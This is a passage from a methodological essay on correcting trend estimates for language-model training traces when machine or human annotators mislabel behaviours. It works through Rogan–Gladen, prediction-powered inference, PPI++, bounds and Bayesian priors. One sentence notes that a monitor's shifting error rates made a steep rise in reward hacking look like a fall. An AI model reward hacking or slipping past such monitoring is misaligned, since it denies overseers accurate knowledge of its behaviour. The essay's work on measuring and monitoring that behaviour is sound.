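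A model can also combine several calls into one. If it used to run a calculation and a check separately and now puts both in one script, it makes half as many calls to do the same work. The fall from 4.4 to 3.5 snippets in the Hint-Engineering model could partly reflect this. Li, Tang and colleagues interpret it as more efficient use of code, which may also be true.

Limits and rewards set by the researchers have similar effects. *TORL* allows one executed call per response by default and ignores any further code, so the log of such a run can't contain a repair. The paper prints an example of the model fixing a failed program, but that presumably comes from a run with a higher limit. Li, Zou and Liu also tried penalising code that fails, and suspect that this encouraged the model to write overly simple programs, in which case a falling failure rate would mean that the model was attempting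 less.

A script can look for many of these changes by counting error handlers, lines per call and calls that hit a limit at each checkpoint. If any of these counts shifts along with the number of logged repairs, people should read some of the traces the rule excludes before treating the log as ground truth.

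## How can human labels correct a trend?

No script can reliably detect when a model checks its work in prose, so for behaviours like verification a person has to read and label a sample of the traces. Researchers can use these calibration labels to measure how often the annotator is wrong and to estimate the true rate, θ, from the annotated rate, p. The main methods differ in how much noise they add and in what they assume about checkpoints without human labels.

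### Reversing the error rates

The oldest method solves the equation for the annotated rate, p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·f. Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ·(Se − f), so:

θ = (p − f) / (Se − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. At the first checkpoint of the false rise, p is 0.125, recall is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, so the estimate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true rate.

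The formula divides by Youden's J, so it has no answer if J is 0. It still works for a test that is worse than chance, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. For example, if constant error rates explain the results of Anwar and colleagues' monitor, J was about −0.18 and a steep rise in hacking looked like a fall. Anyone who knew the monitor's error rates could have used the formula to recover the rise.

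The formula can also give an impossible estimate, either negative if p is lower than f or above 100% if p is higher than recall. Unless sampling noise explains such an estimate, the error rates don't apply to these traces. Suppose the false rise were reversed, with f falling from 0.15 to 0.05. Applying the earlier checkpoint's rates to the later p of 0.125 would give −4%, which is clearly impossible. In the original direction, the same mistake gives 22%, which looks reasonable.

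Recall and the false-positive rate are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into θ:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / J²

Here, n is the number of traces the annotator labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled traces with and without the behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to 0, so uncertainty about f usually matters most.

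A correction can depend on the test results of one or two people, as in an example from Edwards and colleagues. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked the test on 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the test had been right about all 32, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if it had been wrong about two of them, the rate would have been negative.

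An ordinary confidence interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, would extend well below zero here. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly. For language-model judges, Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval. It adds one correct and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, so that a small sample with no mistakes isn't treated as proof of a perfect judge.

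### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. People label a random sample of traces from the checkpoint, and researchers calculate the average difference between the human label and the annotator's label (1 for present, 0 for absent). They add this average to the annotated rate for all the traces:

θ = p + mean of (human label − annotator's label)

Suppose people label 200 traces from each checkpoint in the false rise, and the samples come out exactly as expected.

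| | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People find the behaviour | 20 | 20 |
| Annotator marks | 25 | 43 |
| Average difference | −2.5 points | −11.5 points |
| Annotated rate, all traces | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The false rise disappears if researchers calculate the later checkpoint's error rates from its own human labels. Rogan–Gladen then gives 10% at both checkpoints, since 0.065 / 0.65 is also 0.10.

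Real samples are noisier, and we can calculate the noise for this example with the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). If the annotator has labelled a very large number of traces, prediction-powered inference estimates the change between checkpoints with a standard error of about 3.2 points. Comparing only the two human samples gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so adding the machine labels makes the estimate slightly less precise.

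To see why, it helps to write the estimate in another way:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ·(p in all traces − p in the sample)

Untuned prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1, while setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels. The part in brackets adjusts for luck in drawing the sample. Suppose the later sample happens to include 53 marked traces instead of the expected 43. With λ at 1, the method subtracts ten from the human count, as if the ten extra marked traces had added ten cases of the behaviour. But at this checkpoint only 37% of marked traces contain the behaviour, compared with 2.5% of unmarked ones. Ten more marked traces in place of unmarked ones therefore add only about 3.5 cases, so subtracting ten overcorrects.

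At the first checkpoint, 64% of marked traces and 2.3% of unmarked ones contain the behaviour, so ten extra marked traces add about 6.2 extra cases. Subtracting ten is still too much, but it is better than subtracting nothing. Setting λ to 1 beats ignoring the annotator only if ten extra marks add more than five extra cases. This condition holds at the first checkpoint but not at the later one, and the loss at the later checkpoint is larger than the gain at the first.

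### Tuning the correction

The obvious remedy is to subtract the right amount. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic do this in *PPI++* (2023), which chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the annotator has labelled far more traces than people have, the best value is:

λ = θ(1 − θ)·J / [p(1 − p)]

For yes-or-no labels, this equals precision minus the share of unmarked traces that contain the behaviour, so it is about 0.62 at the first checkpoint and 0.35 at the later one. The standard error of the change falls to about 2.4 points. People would have to read about 305 traces per checkpoint instead of 200 to get the same standard error from human labels alone.

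Fiedler shows that Rogan–Gladen fits the same formula with λ set to 1/J. All four estimates therefore differ only in how strongly they adjust for the luck of the sample:

| Estimate | λ, first checkpoint | λ, later checkpoint | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0 | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | 0.35 | 2.4 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 1 | 1 | 3.2 points |
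| Rogan–Gladen, each checkpoint's own rates | 1.33 | 1.54 | 4.5 points |

All four are centred on the correct answer of no change, but Rogan–Gladen's 95% interval extends nearly 9 points either way, so it would only just rule out the 9-point rise on the original chart. Chen and colleagues prove that Rogan–Gladen always has a larger variance than untuned prediction-powered inference when both use a random sample of the same traces. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no method can beat the best-tuned version of prediction-powered inference without further assumptions.

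The table assumes that machine labels are practically unlimited. If the machine annotator labelled only 1,000 traces per checkpoint beyond the 200 that people read, the standard errors would be about 3.6 points without tuning and 2.5 points with it.

Tuning helps more when the annotator is more accurate. With 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate at both checkpoints, the same 200 labels would give a standard error of 1.4 points. Matching that without the annotator would take about 900 human labels per checkpoint. With a useless annotator, J and λ both go to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. *PPI++* describes tuning as "essentially never worse" than either alternative. A small sample can still give a poor estimate of λ, especially if it contains only 20 traces with the behaviour.

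**Design-based supervised learning** is a close relative that corrects individual labels instead of the average. Each trace that nobody has read keeps the annotator's label. Each trace that someone has read gets a corrected one:

annotator's label + (human label − annotator's label) / π

where π is the probability that researchers chose the trace for reading. If they chose 200 of 10,000 later traces, π is 0.02, so a false positive becomes 1 − 50 = −49 and a missed behaviour becomes 50. These numbers make no sense individually, but they average correctly. The annotator marks 2,150 traces, the 27 false positives in the sample subtract 1,350, the 4 misses add 200, and the total is 1,000, or 10%.

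Researchers can use the corrected labels in a regression, for instance to test whether verification changes over training after adjusting for trace length. They can also have people read marked and unmarked traces at different rates, as long as they record each trace's π.

### Reusing labels from one checkpoint

Using one checkpoint's error rates to correct every checkpoint can enlarge a false trend, although it reduces the human labels needed for a 20-checkpoint chart from 4,000 to 200, at 200 per checkpoint. In the false rise, the first checkpoint's error rates give a corrected value of 0.10 for that checkpoint and (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.22 for the later one. This correction enlarges the false rise from 9 points to 12.

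This happens because a shared correction treats the error as constant and simply reverses Δp = J·Δθ:

Δθ = Δp / J

A shared correction divides every change on the chart by the same number, J. If J is positive, the correction can't turn a rise into a fall or remove a false trend. It also doesn't strengthen the evidence for a change, because the noise grows along with the estimate. It only undoes the shrinkage from constant error, and if part of Δp comes from a change in the annotator, it magnifies that part too.

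Pooling the labels from both checkpoints doesn't help. The pooled false-positive rate is 10%, which gives corrected rates of 3.6% and 16.4%. These average to the true 10%, but the false rise between them is now almost 13 points. Untuned prediction-powered inference also fails if researchers reuse the first checkpoint's average difference of −2.5 points at the second checkpoint, because the estimate there becomes 21.5 − 2.5 = 19% instead of 10%.

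Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen partly because it can remain correct when the labelled and unlabelled data differ, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This holds when only the true rate differs. Suppose the true rate climbs from 10% to 40% while the judge's recall stays at 80% and its false-positive rate at 5%. The judge then flags 35% of traces at the later checkpoint. With labels from the first checkpoint only, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 40%, and prediction-powered inference gives 32.5%. But the result requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the behaviour is present. Training also changes the length, wording and language of traces, which could affect the verdict, so this assumption is risky between the first and last checkpoints of a run.

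### Fiedler's comparison

Fiedler also tried these corrections on the comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using a random third of the questions in each subject for calibration and the rest for testing. The labels came from the answer key, so they contain almost no human error. The shared version of Rogan–Gladen applied error rates from Qwen's answers to both models, as if Qwen were an established model with labels and Gemma 3 a new one without any. The other methods used labels for each model's own answers. Standard PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared method, half from each model.

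These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Differences are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| J, Gemma 3 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| J, Qwen 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
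| Rogan–Gladen, own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the result was already in the wrong direction, and shared calibration made it 2.6 times as large, as expected when dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval covers almost every possible answer because Gemma 3's J was so close to zero that its estimated accuracy could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

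PPI++ got the direction right but tripled the difference, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler presents this as a coverage problem that comes with a very poor judge. I think an unlucky split explains most of it. The published error rates are consistent with a calibration set, a third of the questions, in which Gemma 3 answered 193 of 239 correctly and Qwen answered 163, a lead of 12.6 points. On the remaining questions the lead was only 4.8 points. For Gemma 3, PPI++ gave the judge's verdicts almost no weight, so it mostly reproduced the gap in the calibration labels. Using all 239 questions for each model gave a similar estimate of +14.2 points. With the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, and the same calibration questions, PPI++ gave +13.7 points. A bad annotator can't correct for an unlucky human sample, but that is a different problem from an annotator introducing bias.

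The mathematics results may be more relevant to checkpoints. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge was moderately good at reading both. The interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which didn't rule out that the judge was equally good at both. Shared calibration still produced a clear but false lead for Qwen. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates explains 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which shared calibration underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy. The mismatch was detectable in Mistral Large's recall, which was 6 points lower for Gemma 3, with an interval of 2 to 10 points. Researchers who reuse labels should therefore compare recall and the false-positive rate separately between checkpoints.

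Fiedler's simulations set a true difference of 5 points between two models and a J of 0.3 for the first, then gradually raised J for the second. When the second model's J was 0.3 higher, shared Rogan–Gladen was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with labels for each model stayed fairly stable throughout, but the simulations match its assumptions, so they show how it performs under good conditions.

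The algebra applies fully to checkpoints, but the sizes of the effects probably don't carry over. Checkpoints of one run are more similar to each other, and spotting a sentence that says "let me check" is easier than judging whether reasoning leads to the correct answer. With a J of 0.75, shared calibration multiplies a false trend by 1.33, compared with 2.6 in the biology case.

Even a small mismatch in error rates matters when the reported trend is small, as mathematics shows. Sharing labels between neighbouring checkpoints is reasonable if their error rates are similar at several points in the run. I wouldn't share labels between the first and last checkpoints without checking, because the paper's claim usually depends on that comparison. Fiedler advises keeping the questions paired when calculating intervals. The same applies to checkpoints, which normally attempt the same tasks. A task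 that prompts verification early in training probably does so later, so pairing removes some of the noise from the difference.

### A random sample from each checkpoint

Correcting a checkpoint's overall rate with a random sample of human labels does not require separate error rates for long traces, mixed-language traces, silent checks and so on.

In the example of stated and silent checks, 20% of the late checkpoint's traces are marked, the false-positive rate is 5%, and recall averages 55% because most checks are silent. A random sample from this checkpoint will contain stated and silent checks in about the same proportions, so it will show about the same recall. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 30%, the true rate, without anyone recording which checks were silent. The early checkpoint's recall of 85%, measured when most checks were stated, would give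 about 19% instead.

Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, tested this idea on simulated data with five patterns of error. They compared a correction that used one overall pair of error rates with one that let the rates vary with a characteristic of the people being studied. The simple correction had little bias when the labelled sample had the same mix of people as the target population, even if error varied with the characteristic, but it was biased when the mix differed. The more detailed correction had little bias in any scenario, but it was noisier when some groups had few labelled members.

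Each point on a training chart describes the traces from one checkpoint, so those traces are the target population. A random sample from the whole run matches the run's average mix of traces but not the mix at any particular checkpoint, which is why pooling the labels left a false rise.

A labelled sample may be unrepresentative even if it comes from the right checkpoint. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a rule. A language model labels a sample of posts, and the daily estimates form a line, much like a training chart. A post with a million views counts far more than one with ten. If the model makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates from a convenience sample that counts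 every post equally will be wrong for this measure. The team therefore has people check a random subsample of the posts the model labels, weighted in the same way.

Traces usually count equally, but labellers can easily end up with a convenience sample by picking the ones they can read quickly. Suppose half of the later checkpoint's traces in the false-rise example are short, with a false-positive rate of 5%, and half are long, with a rate of 25%, which gives the example's average of 15%. If people label only short traces, they measure 5%, and the corrected rate is 22% again, as if they had never labelled the later checkpoint. The same could happen if they skip traces in languages or tasks they don't understand.

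Correcting each group separately can fix this if the sample includes enough traces of each kind. A supplement to the 2026 article by Edwards and colleagues describes calculating error rates and applying Rogan–Gladen within each group, then averaging the results using the groups' shares in the full population. Suppose people labelled 150 short traces and 50 long ones from a checkpoint with equal numbers of each, the behaviour is in 10% of traces of either length, and recall is 80% for both. Combining the labels gives a false-positive rate of 10% and a corrected rate of 16.4%. Correcting each length separately gives 10% for both, so the average matches the true rate.

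This works for length because a script can sort every trace by length, even the unread ones. It can't work for silent and stated checks, because sorting the unread traces would require knowing which contain a check. It also fails if the labelled sample has no long traces, which is likely when the labels come from an early checkpoint and the traces have since grown fivefold.

Correcting always adds noise, so Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected line. They switch to Rogan–Gladen only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias relative to people approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The false rise easily meets the first condition, since the false-positive rate is 40% of the annotated rate at the first checkpoint and 70% at the later one. They also distrust sudden increases until someone has checked the most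 influential posts, because false positives push the measured rate of rare violations upwards. Researchers studying training should check decreases too. If the false-positive rate fell from 15% to 5%, the chart would show a false decline as large as the false rise, and nobody following Dobi and colleagues' rule would have a reason to check it.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also requires the predictions to come from a model developed independently of the labelled data. A team can easily violate this by rewriting its annotation prompt until the annotator agrees with 200 human labels, and then using the same labels for the correction. The annotator will look better on the labelled traces than on the others. The team should use some labels to improve the prompt and the rest only for the correction.

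### When people mislabel traces

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. They therefore estimate the rate people would report if they read every trace, and that rate is affected by people's own labeling mistakes.

The equation for annotators applies to people too. Suppose 30% of traces contain a check at both checkpoints, and people wrongly find one in 2% of the others. If people catch 95% of the checks in short early traces but only 75% in long late ones, they will report checks in 29.9% of traces at the first checkpoint and 23.9% at the second. Prediction-powered inference will reproduce this false fall of six points however many traces people label. If the annotator had been perfect, its uncorrected trend would have been flat, and the correction would have introduced the error.

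People make enough mistakes that when one person and a strong annotator disagree about a trace, the person isn't necessarily right. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers' labels with labels that policy experts had settled on. A majority vote of three reviewers had a J about 5 points higher than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 4 points higher in another, so a fair number of the single reviewer's labels were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the single reviewer in both areas, by 0.7 and 4.5 points, although several other model configurations did worse.

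Errors in human labels can make a stable annotator appear to change. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* considers a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity, compared with reference labels that have 90% of each. If the two make mistakes independently, the classifier's recall appears to be 50% when the condition affects 10% of cases and 68% when it affects 30%, even though neither set of error rates has changed. When the condition is rare, a larger share of the cases that the reference labels as positive are really negative, and the classifier's correct answers on those cases are counted as misses. A team that found these figures at an early and a late checkpoint could easily conclude that its annotator had improved as the behaviour became more common.

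If researchers know how often human labellers are wrong, they can correct the human labels first. Sherwin (2022) derives formulas for this in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, and the first step amounts to applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the human labels. Suppose labellers with 90% recall and 90% specificity find the behaviour in 36 of 200 traces. The corrected count is (36 − 0.10 × 200) / 0.80 = 20, or 10% of the traces.

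Correcting the annotator's measured recall requires another assumption. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that such methods require the test's errors to be independent of the reference's errors, given the true condition. Independence is doubtful for traces, because a silent check in the middle of algebra is hard for both people and language models to spot. If both tend to miss the same checks, the annotator's measured recall is too high instead of too low, and the formulas move the estimate in the wrong direction.

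The labellers' error rates must also be estimated. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends having several experts interpret the same cases within the study, since the size of the distortion depends on how reliable the experts are. For a training chart, a few experts could discuss and agree on labels for a subset of traces from each checkpoint, which would give separate error rates for the ordinary labellers early and late in the run.

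Using one error rate for all human labels would repeat the mistake of using the same annotator error rates for every checkpoint. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of machine vibration alarms, reports that reviewers had a false-positive rate of 58% in a blind test of the hardest cases. The study assumed a rate of 5 to 10% for groups of alarms with clear signals and 15 to 30% for a group with many borderline cases, and corrected each group separately. If late traces are harder for people to label than early ones by as much as the borderline alarms were harder than the clear ones, human false positives alone could produce a rise of several percentage points. Having three people read each trace reduces careless mistakes but not the ones they share, such as all three overlooking checks in a language they read poorly.

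## What can be concluded when human labels are few or missing?

People often can't label a random sample from every checkpoint, and readers of a published chart usually have only the annotated rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that these rates alone are compatible with any true rate from 0 to 100%. For example, an annotator that marks 20% of traces might be marking one in five regardless of content. Assuming that the annotator marks traces with the behaviour at least as often as traces without it doesn't narrow this range, because an annotator that ignores content also meets that assumption.

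Some information about the error rates therefore has to come from outside the chart, but it doesn't have to be exact. Researchers can state ranges for recall and the false-positive rate, then report every change in the true rate that fits both the ranges and the chart. Economists call this partial identification.

### Bounding a change

Suppose the annotated rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Researchers believe that recall lies between 0.75 and 0.95 and the false-positive rate between 0.02 and 0.10, and they let each checkpoint take any values in those ranges. For each pair of values, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate. Higher recall lowers the result, and so does a higher false-positive rate, so the extremes lie at two corners:

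| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Lowest true rate (recall 0.95, false-positive rate 0.10) | 0.10 / 0.85 = 0.118 | 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.294 |
| Highest true rate (recall 0.75, false-positive rate 0.02) | 0.18 / 0.73 = 0.247 | 0.33 / 0.73 = 0.452 |

If the ranges are right, the behaviour became more common, by at least 0.294 − 0.247, or about 5 percentage points, and at most 0.452 − 0.118, or about 33. The chart can't narrow this down further.

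This calculation treats the annotated rates as exact. With 500 traces per checkpoint, the lower limit of 5 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so sampling error alone could leave the direction of the change uncertain. With about 1,100 traces per checkpoint, the 95% interval around that limit excludes zero. Machine labels are cheap, so it is easy to label more traces, but doing so will not narrow the gap between 5 and 33 points.

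Chen and colleagues need only half of these assumptions, a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate:

(p − f_max) / (1 − f_max) ≤ θ ≤ p / Se_min

They prove that, for yes-or-no labels, nobody can tighten these limits without further information. In the example, the true rate lies between 0.111 and 0.267 at the first checkpoint and between 0.278 and 0.467 at the later one. It therefore rose by between 1 and 36 percentage points, even allowing for the possibility that the annotator was perfect at either checkpoint.

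### Where the direction is lost

The smallest rise requires an annotator that was strict early and lenient late, with recall going from 75% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 10%. A tipping-point analysis finds how much further an assumption must be relaxed before the conclusion fails. If we raise only the upper limit on the false-positive rate, the smallest possible rise reaches zero at about 15.4%, because the corrected late rate is then (0.35 − 0.154) / (0.95 − 0.154), or about 0.247, the same as the corrected early rate. With a limit above that, the chart is compatible with no change or a decline.

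Readers can then judge whether a late false-positive rate of 15% is believable. It may be for traces that have grown a lot, since the rate reached 18% in the earlier example where false marks accumulated with length. A single change could also produce the worst case, because an annotator that becomes more likely to mark anything shifts both rates at once.

Epidemiologists have applied this method to HIV drug resistance. Among British HIV patients recorded as never treated, the share with drug-resistant virus peaked at 11.3% in 2002 and fell to 7.0% in 2007. Some of these patients may have been treated. *Effect of misclassification of antiretroviral treatment status* recalculates the trend under increasing assumed rates of this error and finds that its shape changes.

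An assumption about how the error changed can narrow the range more than a tighter limit on its size:

| Assumption added to the ranges | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Recall did not improve | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Neither recall nor the false-positive rate increased | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Both stayed constant, at unknown values | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The assumption in the second row is often defensible. If late traces are terser or mix languages, there is little reason to think the annotator finds more of the behaviour in them. Under this assumption, the tipping point for the false-positive rate moves from 15% to about 21%. The assumption is weaker if late traces repeat the behaviour several times, since each repetition gives the annotator another chance to notice it. The assumption in the third row is hard to defend for any run in which traces grew longer.

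The same assumption helps much less when the annotated rate falls. If the rate had fallen from 0.35 to 0.20, the smallest possible fall in the true rate would be 5 points with or without the assumption, because it still allows recall to drop, and a drop in recall produces a false fall. Researchers who report that a behaviour became rarer would have to argue that recall did not get worse, which is usually less plausible than the original assumption.

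### Choosing the ranges

A small pilot gives a better basis for a range than convenient round numbers such as 0.75 to 0.95, which can decide the result. Suppose people label 60 random traces from the late checkpoint and find the behaviour in 20. The annotator marked 17 of those 20 and 2 of the other 40. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 97% for recall and 0.6% to 17% for the false-positive rate. With those ranges at both checkpoints, the true rate could have changed by anywhere from −9 to +52 points, so this pilot does not support the claim of a rise. To justify ranges close to the original ones, people would need a result more like the annotator marking 44 of 50 traces with the behaviour and 7 of 140 without it.

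Chen and colleagues choose their limits in a similar way. They use 1,000 responses that experts had checked for toxicity, of which 65% were toxic. GPT-4 found 79.5% of the toxic responses and correctly left 87.1% of the others unmarked. The calculation replaces these rates with their lower confidence limits, 75.5% and 82.3%, which are set so that the limits for all three models in the study should hold at the same time. This puts the share of toxic responses between 46.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled the same responses but did not narrow the range, because GPT-4's limits were tighter at both ends.

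That range is 28 points wide even though experts had labelled every response. Counting the experts' labels would give the share to within about 3 points, so bounds are a poor use of labels from the checkpoint being measured. Bounds are useful when researchers apply what they learned about the annotator to checkpoints whose responses nobody has read.

A pilot's confidence interval covers only sampling error at the checkpoint where the pilot was run. For other checkpoints, the range has to be wider by as much as the annotation error could have changed. Planted cases and tool-call logs can indicate the size of that change. If recall on logged repairs fell from 0.90 to 0.70 during the run, a range for recall on backtracking that goes no lower than 0.80 is hard to defend.

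Researchers can also use all their human labels at the checkpoint where the annotator's error is least predictable, and bound the true rate at the other. Suppose people read 200 random traces from the late checkpoint and find the behaviour in 35%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 42%. If the true early rate is between 11.8% and 24.7%, as before, the rise is between about 4 and 30 percentage points. This range is hardly narrower than the earlier one of 5 to 33 points, but it no longer depends on any assumption about how accurately the annotator labels late traces.

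### Priors on the error rates

Bounds treat extreme combinations of error rates the same as ordinary ones. A Bayesian analysis instead assigns each error rate a prior, a probability distribution describing what researchers believe about it before seeing the chart. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues explain that the prior supplies information about misclassification that the data lack. *Outcome misclassification*, a tutorial on bias analysis in epidemiology, gives each compared group (for a chart over training, each checkpoint) its own recall and specificity, with priors that can come from a validated subset.

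In the example, if every value in the original ranges is equally likely and all four error rates are independent, there is about a 95% probability that the rise is between 11 and 27 points. This interval is narrower than the bounds because the worst case needs all four rates to be near their limits at once. But much of the narrowing depends on assuming independence. An annotator that becomes more generous moves the rates towards that worst case together, so if this could have happened, the prior has to allow the rates to be correlated.

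Van Hasselt, Bollinger and Bray (2022), in *A Bayesian approach to account for misclassification in prevalence and trend estimation*, apply priors to a trend in American survey data on the misuse of prescription opioids from 2002 to 2014. Some people who misuse opioids don't admit it, and the share who don't may change from year to year. The supplement to the paper derives bounds for several assumptions about this miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. Their formulas for surveys without false positives give these results for our example:

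| Assumption about recall | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|
| Constant | +15 to +43 points |
| Never improves | +15 to +80 points |
| Never gets worse | −65 to +43 points |

The true rise is at least as large as the observed one if the annotator's recall never improves across checkpoints. If recall stays the same or improves, we can't tell whether the true rate rose or fell, because the annotator may have started finding cases it used to miss.

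Van Hasselt and colleagues also let the miss rate vary around an unknown base rate. In the version they use to compare groups, it can differ from the base by up to 25% in either direction in any year. Among white men aged 26 to 49, average misuse was about 2.2 percentage points higher in 2006–2009 than in 2002–2005, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 6.3. From 2006–2009 to 2010–2012, the probability of an increase was only 51 to 52% under every prior they report, including the tightest, which cut the uncertainty by about half. This is reassuring, because any confidence about the direction would have come from the prior without support from the data.

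When applied to annotators, these models are weakest in how they handle false positives, because they assume that the false-positive rate is zero or the same every year. That is reasonable for a survey in which few people falsely report drug misuse, but it excludes the possibility that longer or more fluent traces cause a false rise. To allow for that, researchers would have to give each checkpoint its own false-positive rate, which widens the range of estimates. More traces would make the bounds more precise but wouldn't fix a bad prior, which would still determine which values within the bounds look likely.

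### Constrained likelihood

With a few human labels from a checkpoint, researchers can combine ranges of plausible error rates with the correction methods described earlier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) searches for the true rate, recall and false-positive rate that together make all the human and machine labels most probable. It searches only within the plausible ranges, which stops a small human sample from producing an absurd recall or false-positive rate.

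The ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. With 17 of 20 behaviours marked, the interval for recall is roughly 72% to 91%, much narrower than the 62% to 97% above. These intervals are not safe bounds, because each would exclude the real error rate about a quarter of the time, and both would contain the real rates only a little more than half the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less noise.

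On real data, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all responses alike. Collecting roughly 10% more human labels would give a similar reduction. A version that sets separate ranges for responses with higher and lower judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

If the assumed error rates are wrong, labelling more traces with the annotator does not remove the bias. As in the equation for Δp, mistakes about the false-positive rate matter most when the behaviour is rare.

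Ranges taken from the wrong checkpoint can produce a wrong estimate. In the false rise, where only the false-positive rate changes, suppose a team carries over ranges of 75 to 85% for recall and 3 to 8% for the false-positive rate. At the later checkpoint, it has 200 human labels, 20 of them positive, and 10,000 machine labels. The method estimates a true rate of about 17% instead of 10%. The human labels alone give 10%, but there are fifty times as many machine labels, and the ranges don't allow for enough false positives to account for all the extra positive marks. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by using labels from the same model they are evaluating, so a team should build new ranges at each checkpoint.

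### Three annotators and no human labels

The error rates of several annotators can sometimes be worked out from their marks alone. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of marks on a trace, such as "only the first marks it". The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate, three recalls and three false-positive rates. If each annotator's marks carry some information and their mistakes are independent, the equations relating the shares to the unknowns have two solutions, which differ only in swapping "present" and "absent". Assuming that a particular annotator is better than chance rules out one of the two.

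Researchers can let the error rates change during training by solving the equations separately at each checkpoint, but two annotators provide only three numbers per checkpoint for five unknowns. Two annotators would be enough for two checkpoints with different true rates if the error rates were the same at both, but the error rates may differ.

The independence assumption is demanding because it requires that, among traces containing the behaviour, one annotator's miss does not make another's more likely. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes it by requiring independence only among texts with the same observed features, such as length, language and style. Annotators may then share a difficulty with long traces, if the model accounts for length. The method still fails if they share a difficulty that the recorded features do not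 capture.

Silent checks are such a difficulty. Suppose three annotators label the traces from the earlier example, where most checks are stated early and silent late. Each has the same error rates as the annotator there (marking 90% of stated checks, 40% of silent ones and 5% of traces with none), and their mistakes are independent within each kind of trace. Solving the equations without separating stated from silent checks gives:

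| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% |
| Each annotator's annotated rate | 29% | 20% |
| Estimated true rate | 28% | 18% |
| Estimated recall (actual) | 89% (85%) | 76% (55%) |
| Estimated false-positive rate (actual) | 6% (5%) | 8% (5%) |

The uncorrected chart shows a false drop of 9 points, and the correction increases it to about 10. The equations allow only two kinds of trace, so they count many silent checks as absent and overestimate recall.

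A fourth annotator would help here, because four annotators produce more label patterns than are needed to fit the model, and researchers can test whether it fits the extra ones. With 1,000 late traces and a fourth annotator like the others, this test would probably reveal the poor fit. But if all the annotators marked silent checks only 5% of the time, as often as they mark traces with no check, the model would fit perfectly and its estimate would fall from 27% to 9%. No test based on their labels could reveal the mistake, because these annotators can't distinguish a silent check from no check.

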